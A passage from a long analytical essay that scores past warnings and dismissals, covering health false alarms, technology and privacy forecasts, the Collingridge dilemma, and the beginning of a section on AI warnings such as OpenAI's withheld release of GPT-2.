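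The chapter also suggests that false positives do less lasting damage than ignored warnings, because people can quickly discover that they were false. That was true of swine flu, where it took one winter, but much less true of irradiation. The United States withdrew its permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow the treatment of spices until 1983. Food poisoning continued in the meantime, although better hygiene could also have prevented some of it.

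### How much depends on the rules

Hansen and Tickner classify four of 88 cases, under 5%, as false positives and conclude that false positives are "few and far between". But the figure depends heavily on which cases can count as false.

The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism was a false alarm. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems and autism, and suggested a possible connection with the vaccine. Several large studies found no such connection, and in 2004 ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for that interpretation. The case is not a regulatory false positive, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout. But many British parents acted on the claim by refusing the vaccine for their children, and a definition that considers only what governments do will miss this kind of harm.

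The label "unregulated alarm" applies to alarms whether or not they were true. The 11 cases include the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, but also the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The 32 undecided cases are a bigger problem because they make up more than a third of the total.

The same verdicts therefore give very different results under different rules:

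| Rule | False | Cases counted | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's rule | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Leave out the undecided cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Compare only false positives and real risks | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Also count every unregulated alarm as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Also count every undecided case as false | 47 | 75 | 63% |

The last rule is unreasonable, since some of the undecided risks may well prove real. The 35% is also slightly too high, because counting the Dalkon Shield as a real risk gives 14 out of 43, or 33%. For the ordinary question of whether an alarm was justified, 33% is more useful than 5%, but it leaves out the cases that scientists had not settled.

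Cox instead questioned the 28 "real" risks. Cox thought it an excellent idea to test the precautionary principle against past cases, but argued that the researchers had accepted weak evidence of danger. For example, they had treated the lack of a known safe threshold for a substance, or a company's contamination of its own product, as a sign of real risk. They had also treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as how much contaminated soil a child might swallow, as measurements. Using such criteria, the researchers could have classified a harmless substance as dangerous, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

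If Cox is right about half of the 28, moving those 14 to the undecided group leaves four false positives and 14 real risks. The share of false positives in this comparison then rises from 13% to 22%. Cox's argument would show only that the evidence did not justify calling those 14 risks real, not that any of them was a false alarm.

Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue. In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner kept their count of genuine false positives at four. They conceded that sorting the cases is partly subjective and that other researchers might reach different totals, but remained confident that genuine false positives are rare. They published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

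### What the 88 cases are a sample of

Neither side in that exchange can use these 88 cases to estimate how often warnings in general are right, since each case was included only because somebody had called it an overreaction. The count instead measures how well those dismissals held up. Hansen and Tickner judged that the people who dismissed the risks were wrong in 28 cases, and clearly right in only four where governments had acted on the supposed danger.

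That is a poor record, especially since writers of books about needless regulation can choose their best examples. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some of the claims came from companies deliberately trying to create doubt about the dangers of their products. They cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists and politicians for this purpose. But the list would not include needless rules that nobody complained about, so their number remains unknown.

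The comparison with ignored warnings has a similar weakness. The chapter calls false positives rare "as compared to false negatives", meaning real dangers that governments failed to act on, but it is not based on a similar search for false negatives. The two *Late lessons* volumes describe a few dozen, which the editors chose because they were important.

The low count of false positives also doesn't show that they would remain rare if regulators took more precaution. Hansen and colleagues concluded in 2007 that worry about false positives is no reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future. But according to the later chapter, regulators had mostly tried to avoid false positives, and courts and slow procedures often prevented them from acting early. False positives should be rare under those conditions. An agency that acts only when a danger is at least 90% likely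 will be wrong no more than one time in ten, if its estimates are sound. It could be wrong much more often if it began to act on dangers that were only 30% likely, though acting might still be worthwhile if the danger were severe enough.

### Why the two counts differ

Mazur judged 13 of 31 warnings false, or 42%, while Hansen and Tickner's headline figure is under 5%. Much of the difference comes from how each study handled disagreement among scientists. Mazur usually accepted the mainstream scientific view and reached a verdict on all 31 cases. Hansen and Tickner required stronger agreement and left 32 of their cases undecided.

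Some subjects therefore got different verdicts. Mazur counted the cranberry alarm as false, and wrote that silicone breast implants do not cause degenerative disease and that the electromagnetic fields around power lines probably don't cause a significant increase in leukaemia. Hansen and Tickner listed all three subjects as undecided. If we move them to the false alarms under the fourth rule in the table, the share becomes 18 out of 46, or 39%, close to Mazur's figure.

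The similar results don't mean that one study confirms the other, since their samples were so different and partly overlapped. Hansen and Tickner name Mazur's book as one of their main sources and credit it for seven of their 88 cases. About eleven of Mazur's 31 subjects, including DDT, cyclamate and fluoridation, appear in both studies, counting those that Hansen and Tickner took from other authors. Southern corn leaf blight, one of the four accepted false positives, also came from Lawless's collection, but Mazur had left it out because it did not seriously threaten human health.

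## Scored forecasts: predicting a technology and predicting its effects

Most of the hazards in those health studies, such as pesticides on fields and X-ray machines in shoe shops, already existed when people first warned about them, so the only question was whether they did harm. A warning about a future technology involves two forecasts, that the technology will arrive and that it will then cause the harm. Several researchers have scored old predictions, and their results suggest that people find it harder to foresee a technology's effects on society than the technology itself.

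### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened afterwards. The sample contained 1,556 published predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980). Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true.

Accuracy varied widely by subject. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that Wise sorted the predictions into 18 areas, with a median of 45% right. Housing was the worst, with about four of 22 forecasts right (18%), and new materials was the best, with about 14 of 18 (78%). These numbers are small, so some of the spread could be chance.

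Wise also found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This is plausible, because predicting cheap cars requires being right about engines and factories, while predicting their effects on cities also requires being right about how millions of drivers, shopkeepers and councils will respond.

Expertise made little difference to accuracy. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to it, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated. Armstrong describes the same study slightly differently and says people with relevant experience did a little better than outsiders.

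In this sample, predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, although people who dismiss a warning often treat "nothing much will change" as the safe forecast.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported how the list had turned out.

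*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports how eight judges independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 (a good prediction that had come true) or lower. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

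About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing, where capability was already rising and cost falling in 1967. Armer relied on the same trend when he told the Senate that recording small purchases would become affordable.

Several of the 100 items concerned the surveillance or control of people. The verdicts below show whether each item, as written, had happened by the end of 2000.

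| Forecast | By the end of 2000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will centralise or link personal and business records | Credit bureaus and marketers had done this for most American adults | Right |
| Credit and banking systems will work automatically in real time | Shops could check a card in seconds, though cheques were still common | Mostly right |
| New and possibly pervasive techniques will allow surveillance and control of people | Street cameras and the monitoring of office computers had spread | Right, but hard to get wrong |
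| Propaganda and education will change behaviour more reliably | Advertisers had more data, but no good evidence showed that they persuaded people more reliably | Unproven |

The two clearest successes were forecasts about keeping and processing records, and the doubtful one was about changing what people do. Fears about Cambridge Analytica fit the same pattern. The company did obtain the data, but nobody has shown that it changed votes.

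Muehlhauser doubts that we can learn much about the forecasters' skill from their overall score of 45%. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so we can't tell how bold each forecast was. Many forecasts were also ambiguous, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser thinks they did mean the list as predictions.

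If so, they were much too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also listed "less likely" innovations separately and called them even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Each of the 100 main forecasts should therefore have been more than 83% likely.

The low score seems fairly reliable. Andy Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, regraded the list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

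### Are futurists hopeless or merely mediocre?

In a 2022 review of futurists, Luu found much worse records than this, scoring Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others had made too few checkable predictions to score. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people for their accuracy.

Luu thinks these futurists extended trends without understanding what drove them, applied one big idea to every subject and rarely studied their own failures. Dixon, for example, saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that by 2005 people would have a huge number of lines at home.

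For comparison, Luu looked at people who had predicted well. Steve Yegge, a programmer, scored 4.5 out of 9 for predictions he made in 2004. In the 1990s, Microsoft executives wrote memos foreseeing that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was. They and Yegge knew their subject in detail and were hard on their own mistakes. But Luu chose these examples from memory and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Wise's much larger sample gives little support to the idea that experts predict better, although a credential is not the same as a detailed understanding of a problem.

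The economist Bryan Caplan had the best score, reporting 23 wins from 23 bets. Caplan mostly bets against other people's extreme predictions, and can decline any bet that looks risky. Someone who dismisses warnings can build an impressive record the same way, by disputing only the most extreme ones.

Holden Karnofsky reaches a more favourable conclusion in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. To test this objection, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb used only their nonfiction, because the three writers were famous for entertaining stories, not for being right.

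Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and that the graders could settle, 171 out of 389 were correct, or 44%. Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting one set of Karnofsky's totals from the other gives a comparison that he does not make himself:

| Writer | Correct about technology alone | Correct about technology and society |
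|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers were less accurate when their predictions involved society, which agrees with Wise's finding about a different period. Few of these predictions were warnings, so the 35% is not a base rate for predictions of harm.

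Part of the disagreement between Luu and Karnofsky comes from the grading. Arb left 69 ambiguous predictions and near misses out of its percentages, and counting them as failures would lower the 44% to 37%. Some of the successes are also debatable. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, "though a manned expedition will be in the works". Karnofsky calls this a bingo. In 2014 NASA hoped to send people to Mars in the 2030s but had no funded landing mission, so a stricter grader could mark half the prediction wrong.

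Karnofsky also cites two assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but almost three times as many of those for 2019 were false as true. Even the 2019 result is much better than Luu's 7%. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were "at least partly" right, which is a generous standard.

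Luu and Karnofsky also ask different questions. Luu's is whether to believe a confident futurist, and Karnofsky's is whether careful guesses about the distant future are worth anything. If about 40% of bold predictions come true, it would be a mistake to rely on any one of them or to ignore them all.

### Forecasts of privacy in 2025

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The prediction could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

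For *The Future of Privacy* (2014), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether policymakers and companies would create a trusted "privacy-rights infrastructure" by 2025. The full wording, quoted by Digital Trends, also required the system to be secure, popularly accepted and easy to use, and to leave room for business innovation. More than 2,500 people answered, and 55% said no.

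In the table below, a forecast counts as right only if every stated condition held at the end of 2025. The evidence comes from the United States unless the forecast concerned other countries. A forecast that no evidence could contradict gets no score. The cyberattack question comes from another Pew survey of experts that year.

| Forecast for 2025 | Who made it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
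| A trusted privacy-rights infrastructure will exist | 45% of respondents | Congress passed no general privacy law, and in 2023 81% of adults worried about companies' use of data | Wrong |
| A cyberattack will cause a nation widespread harm, meaning significant loss of life or tens of billions of dollars in losses | 61% of respondents | The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion, spread over many countries | Probably wrong |
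| Most people will see the loss of privacy as a fact of life | The general view, according to Deseret News (2014) | In 2023, 73% felt they had little or no control over the data companies collected, but most still worried about it | Partly right |
| Younger generations will not appreciate or understand privacy | An anonymous respondent quoted by UPI (2014) | In a 2023 Cisco survey, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to ask companies what data they held | Wrong |
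| Orwell may have been "optimistic" about Big Brother | A government adviser quoted by UPI | No agreed test exists | No score |

The 55% who expected no trusted system were right, but this is weak evidence of foresight. The split was nearly even, and Elon University describes the survey as "opt-in", so the respondents may not represent experts in general. "No" was also easier to get right, because a single missing condition was enough to make it correct. If each of five conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, all five would be met only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

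Pew and Elon University had also asked experts in 2004 to respond to statements about 2014. According to Elon, the researchers wrote these to provoke discussion and did not necessarily believe them. One statement was that networked devices would allow more surveillance, leading to more arrests. Surveillance certainly grew, and the arrests probably did too, since American mobile carriers reported 1.3 million requests for customer data from law enforcement in 2011, but nobody counted how many arrests followed.

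Another statement predicted at least one "devastating" attack on the country's information networks or power grid within ten years. None happened, so the forecast was wrong. As a warning, it remains undecided under the five-part rule, because companies and governments spent heavily on security and there is no good comparison to show what that spending prevented.

Two hopeful statements also failed. One was that larger online social networks would increase trust in society, but Americans were no more likely in 2014 than in 2004 to say that most people can be trusted. The other was that the internet would substantially increase civic involvement, but the share of Americans who volunteered, one measure of involvement, fell from 28.8% to 25.3%. The difficulty of predicting effects is therefore no reason to favour dismissals over warnings, since anyone who says a technology will mostly do good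 is also predicting its effects.

### Multiplying the two forecasts

The chance that a warning about a future technology comes true is the chance that the technology arrives, multiplied by the chance that it causes the harm if it does:

P(arrival and harm) = P(arrival) × P(harm, given arrival)

Suppose a device has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 40% chance of causing a particular harm if it does. A warning that predicts both has a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) of coming true. When both steps are uncertain, the combined probability is always lower than either one alone. People can miss this when the story is persuasive, because each extra detail makes the story easier to imagine but also adds something that has to come true.

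Multiplying the science fiction writers' 51% and 35% in this way would be a mistake. Some of their predictions about society presumably failed because the technology never arrived, so the 35% already includes those failures.

The same arithmetic makes dismissals easier to get right. In the invented case, someone who says the harm will not happen has an 80% chance of being right, because only one of the two steps has to fail. The reason for a dismissal therefore matters. If someone said that companies would use the device responsibly, and the device never worked, they have shown no insight into companies.

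A warning is also more likely to come true if it covers more possibilities. If the device could cause three harms, each with an independent 40% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Multiplying by the 50% chance that the device arrives gives 39%. But a legislature can do much less with a warning that "something bad will happen" than with a warning about one particular misuse.

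Many of the privacy warnings didn't depend on predicting the technology, because it already existed. Retail Credit held tens of millions of files when Westin attacked it in 1970. Mobile carriers were already building systems to locate phones when EPIC wrote to regulators in 2001, and outside developers could already collect data about Facebook users' friends when Denham objected in 2009. If the technology is certain to arrive, the 20% in the example above becomes 40%.

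Gallagher's warning about the national data centre had no such advantage, and nobody built the centre. Agre's warning about face recognition also depended on a technology that barely worked in 2001, and the software took well over a decade to become good enough.

Even when a technology already exists, its effects are uncertain. Radio tags were already on sale when campaigners predicted that shops would use them to follow customers, and the iPhone's fingerprint reader already existed when people predicted that prints would be stored centrally. Critics of credit files and mobile carriers had more evidence, because they could see how companies such as Retail Credit and Leap Wireless were already behaving.

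## What separated accurate warnings from the rest

Critics who could see a misuse already happening had an advantage over critics who had to imagine it. Anyone deciding which warnings to believe could have checked for this at the time. The cases so far suggest it would also have helped to check whether anyone stood to profit from the misuse and whether a law or the technology's design hindered it.

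The table below codes 16 warnings and four dismissals. The first four columns record whether, when the critic spoke, the misuse had already happened somewhere on a small scale, someone stood to gain from it, its cost was falling, and organisations already held the data. The next column gives the main barrier, if there was one. The last two record whether the warning named a particular kind of culprit and victim, and whether it predicted that large numbers of people would change their beliefs or behaviour, beyond using the technology. A dash means the feature does not apply. For a dismissal, the codes describe the harm its author played down.

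| Claim | Already happening | Someone gains | Cost falling | Data held | Barrier | Culprit and victim named | Mass change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armer, electronic payments, 1968 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cost | No | No | Hit |
| EPIC, phone locations, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law | Yes | No | Hit |
| Agre, face recognition, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accuracy | No | Yes | Hit |
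| Denham, friends' data, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law | Yes | No | Hit |
| Blumberg and Eckersley, location records, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | No | Hit |
| Activists, Myanmar, 2012–15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | None | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| Gallagher, central files, 1967 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law | No | No | Partial hit |
| Online predators, mid-2000s | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Law | Yes | No | Partial hit |
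| Contact tracing, central records, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Law or promise | No | No | Partial hit |
| Contact tracing, records on phones, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Design | No | No | Averted harm |
| Westin, gossip in credit files, 1970 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | No | Partly averted |
| Radio tags in shops, 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Short range | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Central store of iPhone fingerprints, 2013 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Design | Yes | No | False alarm |
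| One score for every Chinese citizen, 2015–18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Comics and delinquency, 1954 | No | No | No | – | None | No | Yes | Probably a false alarm |
| Filter bubbles, 2001 and 2011 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No | Yes | Open |
| *Dismissal:* PCIA, phone locations, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law | Yes | No | Wrong |
| *Dismissal:* Thierer, phone locations, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | No | Wrong |
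| *Dismissal:* Quiggin, Y2K in small organisations, 1999 | No | No | – | – | None | No | No | Correct |
| *Dismissal:* Castro, Google's privacy policy, 2012 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law | Yes | No | Correct |

Some of these codes are debatable. EPIC's main evidence was a carrier's argument about its legal duties, not a case of misuse, so its warning gets a "No" in the first column. The Myanmar warning gets a "Yes" for mass change because it predicted that posts would lead people to violence, though many of the attackers may have hated the Rohingya already.

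### The features that went with hits

A feature is useful only if it is more common among true warnings than among false alarms. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of true warnings with the feature by the share of false alarms with it. A ratio near 1 means the feature is almost no help in telling the two apart. Misuse had already begun in four of the six true warnings (67%) and one of the four false alarms (25%), which gives a ratio of 2.7.

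| Feature | Hits | False alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data already held | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 3.0 |
| Misuse already happening | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 2.7 |
| Someone gains | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1.3 |
| Falling cost | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1.3 |
| Claim of mass change | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 1.3 |
| Culprit and victim named | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.9 |
| No barrier | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.7 |

The best sign that a warning would prove accurate was that somebody already held the data. People who feared radio tags and the iPhone's fingerprint reader had to assume that companies would first build databases that did not exist. Mobile carriers and Facebook already had their users' data, so misuse required only a decision to share it. Contact tracing is an exception, because researchers were partly right about records that most governments had not yet begun to collect.

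Profit and falling costs hardly distinguished the accurate warnings from the rest, although both were important reasons why misuse happened. Computing became cheaper throughout these decades, and somebody could have profited from almost every misuse in the table, including those that never happened, such as shops tracking their customers by radio tag.

Warnings that named a culprit and a victim weren't more accurate either, because those details can be wrong, as with the predator who poses as a child.

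The ratio for mass change is misleading because two of the hits included such a claim but were judged accurate mostly for other reasons. Cameras do track people, as Agre predicted, but there is much less evidence about how many people now avoid public activities as a result. It is well documented that people used Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar, but not how much of the blame belongs to Facebook. Warnings that rest mainly on a change in mass opinion, such as the one about filter bubbles, tend to remain unresolved.

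These features show that a misuse is possible, but not that anyone intends it, so they don't work as a checklist for accurate warnings. By 2018 China had local trials, a government with a motive, plenty of data and no obvious barrier, so the alarm about it has exactly the same codes as Blumberg and Eckersley's warning. It was still false, because the government had no plan for a single national score.

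Existing laws did not prevent misuse by mobile carriers, Facebook's app developers, online predators or the German police, though they may have reduced it. Where records stayed on phones, nobody is known to have obtained them in bulk. Technical barriers were less reliable when they depended on high costs or poor accuracy, because costs fell and accuracy improved after Armer and Agre gave their warnings. We separated legal from technical barriers after seeing the results, so the distinction needs testing on other cases.

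Armer suggested another feature in 1968, when he pointed out that market forces would do little to protect the privacy of people in credit files because they were not the bureau's customers. People whose friends installed Facebook quizzes were third parties too. Apple may have shown restraint with fingerprints partly because they belonged to its own customers. But being a customer did not always protect people, since mobile carriers sold the locations of their own subscribers.

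### Whether, how much and by whom

Disputes about old warnings often mix up three questions: whether misuse would occur, how large it would be, and who would commit it. Critics did best on the first. In 2009, Blumberg and Eckersley listed things that location records could reveal, beginning with whether someone had gone to an anti-war rally and including visits to healthcare facilities and places of worship. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 orders against the brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics covered data on participation in protests, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The FTC (2025) also alleged that Gravy had sold lists of people who visited healthcare facilities and places of worship.

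The early critics were less successful at predicting who would do it. None foresaw brokers like Mobilewalla, whose case was the first in which the FTC alleged that collecting data from advertising auctions for other purposes was unfair. Gallagher and the Center for Democracy and Technology had focused on the government, while companies built the files that people later misused.

Most critics gave no figure for the scale of the harm they predicted. Those who did suggest a scale were sometimes far too high. Researchers warned of "unprecedented" surveillance through contact tracing, but the surveillance that followed amounted to a handful of police investigations. The theft of 5.6 million fingerprints led to no known wave of fraud. The grim exception is Myanmar, where the warnings did not overstate the harm.

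One plausible reason for these differences is that some misuses are much easier to repeat than others. A broker can sell a million people's location data almost as easily as one person's, but a thief has to use stolen fingerprints one victim at a time. None of the seven features accounts for how easily a misuse can be repeated.

### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who runs a business intelligence firm, tried to solve the same problem in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They call people who foresee disasters Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. Clarke told Big Think that they studied seven past Cassandras, including experts who predicted the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They then looked at seven people who might be Cassandras today.

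According to The Washington Times (2017), the Cassandra Coefficient is a checklist of 24 factors in four parts, and the user scores each part as high, medium, low or absent.

| Part | Examples of factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | The event has never happened before; other experts wrongly agree that it won't |
| The decision-makers | Nobody in particular is responsible for acting; the remedy offends their politics |
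| The person who warns | Proven expertise; reliance on data; a habit of questioning |
| The critics | A personal or professional stake; the excuse that now is not the time |

In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke describes a data scientist who repeatedly told Equifax that hackers could break in, but several people shared responsibility for acting on the warnings. Clarke also offers a simple test: true Cassandras ask other experts to prove them wrong, and the experts can't.

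The main problem with Clarke and Eddy's checklist is that they based it on seven past cases chosen because the warnings had come true. Even if all seven people relied on data, that would be a sign of a true warning only if people who raised false alarms relied on data less often, which these cases can't show. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, describes the same habit among political scientists, who try to explain revolutions by studying only revolutions. A reader commenting on Clarke's article *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette made a similar objection, that someone who started a blog for every major city and predicted an economic crash in each would be right about a few but deserve no credit. A newer book, discussed in the CIA's *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025), at least examines both successes and failures.

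A professional investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor tested the checklist in a review of the book, starting with the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's own successes. The person who warned scored high, but the warning and the critics scored low, so the checklist would have given a true warning fairly low priority. The reviewer then tried four other warnings, including one about the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, which is water, and kept getting the answer "maybe".

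It is also unclear what the score measures. Clarke told Big Think that the checklist helps tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little", but The Washington Times describes it as a way to judge whether people will accept a warning. Many of the factors fit the second purpose better. For instance, an off-putting personality may explain why officials ignored someone, but people who raise false alarms can be off-putting too.

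Forecasts are a fairer test. At the MIT event, Clarke said the sea could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even 6 metres by 2075 would now require an average rise of about 12 centimetres a year, and the sea is rising by less than one centimetre a year. Clarke deserves credit for giving a figure and a date, but the forecast looks very likely to fail.

### Mazur's hallmarks and the campaigners

Mazur's hallmarks of true health warnings have a firmer basis than Clarke's, because Mazur also studied false alarms. Both favour experts with data, but Mazur's best sign of a true warning was that it came from ordinary research at a recognised institution, while Clarke looks for an outlier whom other experts reject.

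Mazur found campaigners and officials much less reliable than scientists, but campaigners seem to have done better on digital misuse. EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the activists in Myanmar all have accurate warnings in the table, and only one of the false alarms, about radio tags, came mainly from a campaign group. Denham, who also gave an accurate warning, was a government official. Sunstein is an academic, but it is still unclear whether his warning about polarisation was right.

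The comparison with Mazur isn't fair, because most of the digital cases are famous for the harm that followed. But the difference may still be real, because showing that a chemical causes cancer usually takes a laboratory or a large medical study. Seeing that a privacy law doesn't cover a carrier's contractors takes reading the law and understanding the business, which campaigners can do as well as anyone. The categories also overlap. Blumberg, for example, wrote for a campaign group but gave an email address at Stanford's mathematics department.

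### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, explained why even good warnings often fail to change anything. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason is that people by then depend on the technology or profit from it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how such groups obstruct controls.

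The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are an extreme example, because a critic in 1930 could not have given a good reason to worry about ozone. Engineers developed them as refrigerants between 1928 and 1930, a year before scientists confirmed that the ozone layer existed, according to Andrews in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*. Nobody identified the danger until 1974, and governments did not agree to phase out the worst of the chemicals until 1987.

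The same difficulty affects the two most useful features in the table. Companies usually don't hold the data, and misuse usually doesn't begin, until the technology is in use. A regulator who waits for both signs will act on fewer false alarms but face an industry that is harder to change. The Federal Communications Commission had its easiest chance to write location rules in 2002, when the market barely existed.

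When people act early on a warning, nobody may ever learn whether they needed to. Armer told the Senate in 1968 that the hearings of 1966 and 1967 had greatly affected the political prospects of the national data centre. The centre was easy to stop because nobody had built it, but that also left Gallagher's warning about it untested.

Collingridge's main advice was to make decisions that are easy to correct and to keep several options open. A system of many small units, for instance, is easier to change than one that depends on a few large ones. Genus and Stirling add that even when little is known about a new technology, similar past decisions may provide the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake, which is the best reason to study old warnings.

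Small trials that look for harm can also provide evidence sooner. Andrews examined four cases (the refrigerants, drones, the drug thalidomide and Facebook's news feed) and found that all of them apparently lacked testing for harm to society. Social media companies did run local trials, but only to confirm that their products worked.

### What the correct dismissals rested on

The best dismissals rested on a fact about how the system worked or what people were doing with it. Quiggin's group argued that most organisations could fix Y2K faults as they appeared. Daum and Brussee read the Chinese regulations. Wolak and colleagues drew on research, including surveys of police, to show that few online predators posed as teenagers. Readers could have checked each of these reasons at the time.

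The dismissals that failed relied more on people behaving well or protecting themselves. PCIA relied on companies to adopt protective technology, Thierer on phone users to turn tracking off, and Balakrishnan on Singapore's government to use contact-tracing data only for contact tracing.

Some people dismiss warnings by assuming that something won't happen because it never has, which Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome". In the 1960s, for example, Herman Miller argued that census records had never caused a scandal. A long history without scandal is some evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence about a new system that combines scattered records.

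Even a correct technical reason for dismissing a warning can go out of date, as it did with face recognition. Such a dismissal is more useful if it includes the changes that would make the danger real.

Castro's forecast about Google's privacy policy succeeded for a different reason. He said only that there would be no "massive" harm, which is a much safer claim than saying there would be none. The data existed and Google stood to gain, so the stronger claim might easily have failed.

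### How to test these patterns properly

There are too few cases here for statistics. The best result, for data already held, rests on five hits and three false alarms. If we shuffled the verdicts at random, a split this favourable would turn up about 11% of the time (3 in 28). If we treat the seven features we tried as independent, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 55% (1 − 0.893⁷). Recoding one case can also change a result a lot. If we counted shops as already holding the data for tracking customers, because of loyalty cards, the ratio for data already held would fall from 3.0 to 1.5.

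Another weakness is that the cases were not chosen at random. Whoever codes them also knows how they ended, and a barrier looks weaker once someone has overcome it. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that trying to ignore the outcome would hardly help.

A better study would begin with a complete set of documents, such as every comment filed with American regulators about new communications technology between 1995 and 2010. The set would include dismissals as well as warnings, and many claims that are now forgotten. Researchers would draw a random sample and publish their scoring rules before looking up any outcomes.

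One team would then code the features from the text alone, with company and product names removed. A second team would score the outcomes without seeing those codes. The researchers would look for places where people ignored each warning, to tell averted harms from false alarms. They would search for patterns in half the sample and test them on the other half.

The study would have to be large. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of true warnings and 40% of false alarms. Researchers would need about 100 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one warning in five comes true, they would have to code about 500 warnings to get 100 true ones, or about 1,000 if they held half back for the test.

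## AI warnings and dismissals whose results are in

Some claims about AI are now old enough to score the same way as those about credit files or phone locations. They include warnings of misuse, accidents and lost jobs, and predictions that AI was many years away from abilities it now has. The claims below are well known, so the share that came true is not a base rate for AI claims in general.

### The language model that OpenAI held back

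On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers usually published such models in full, but OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was releasing only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media.

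The next day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised the complaints of many academics, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could have no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

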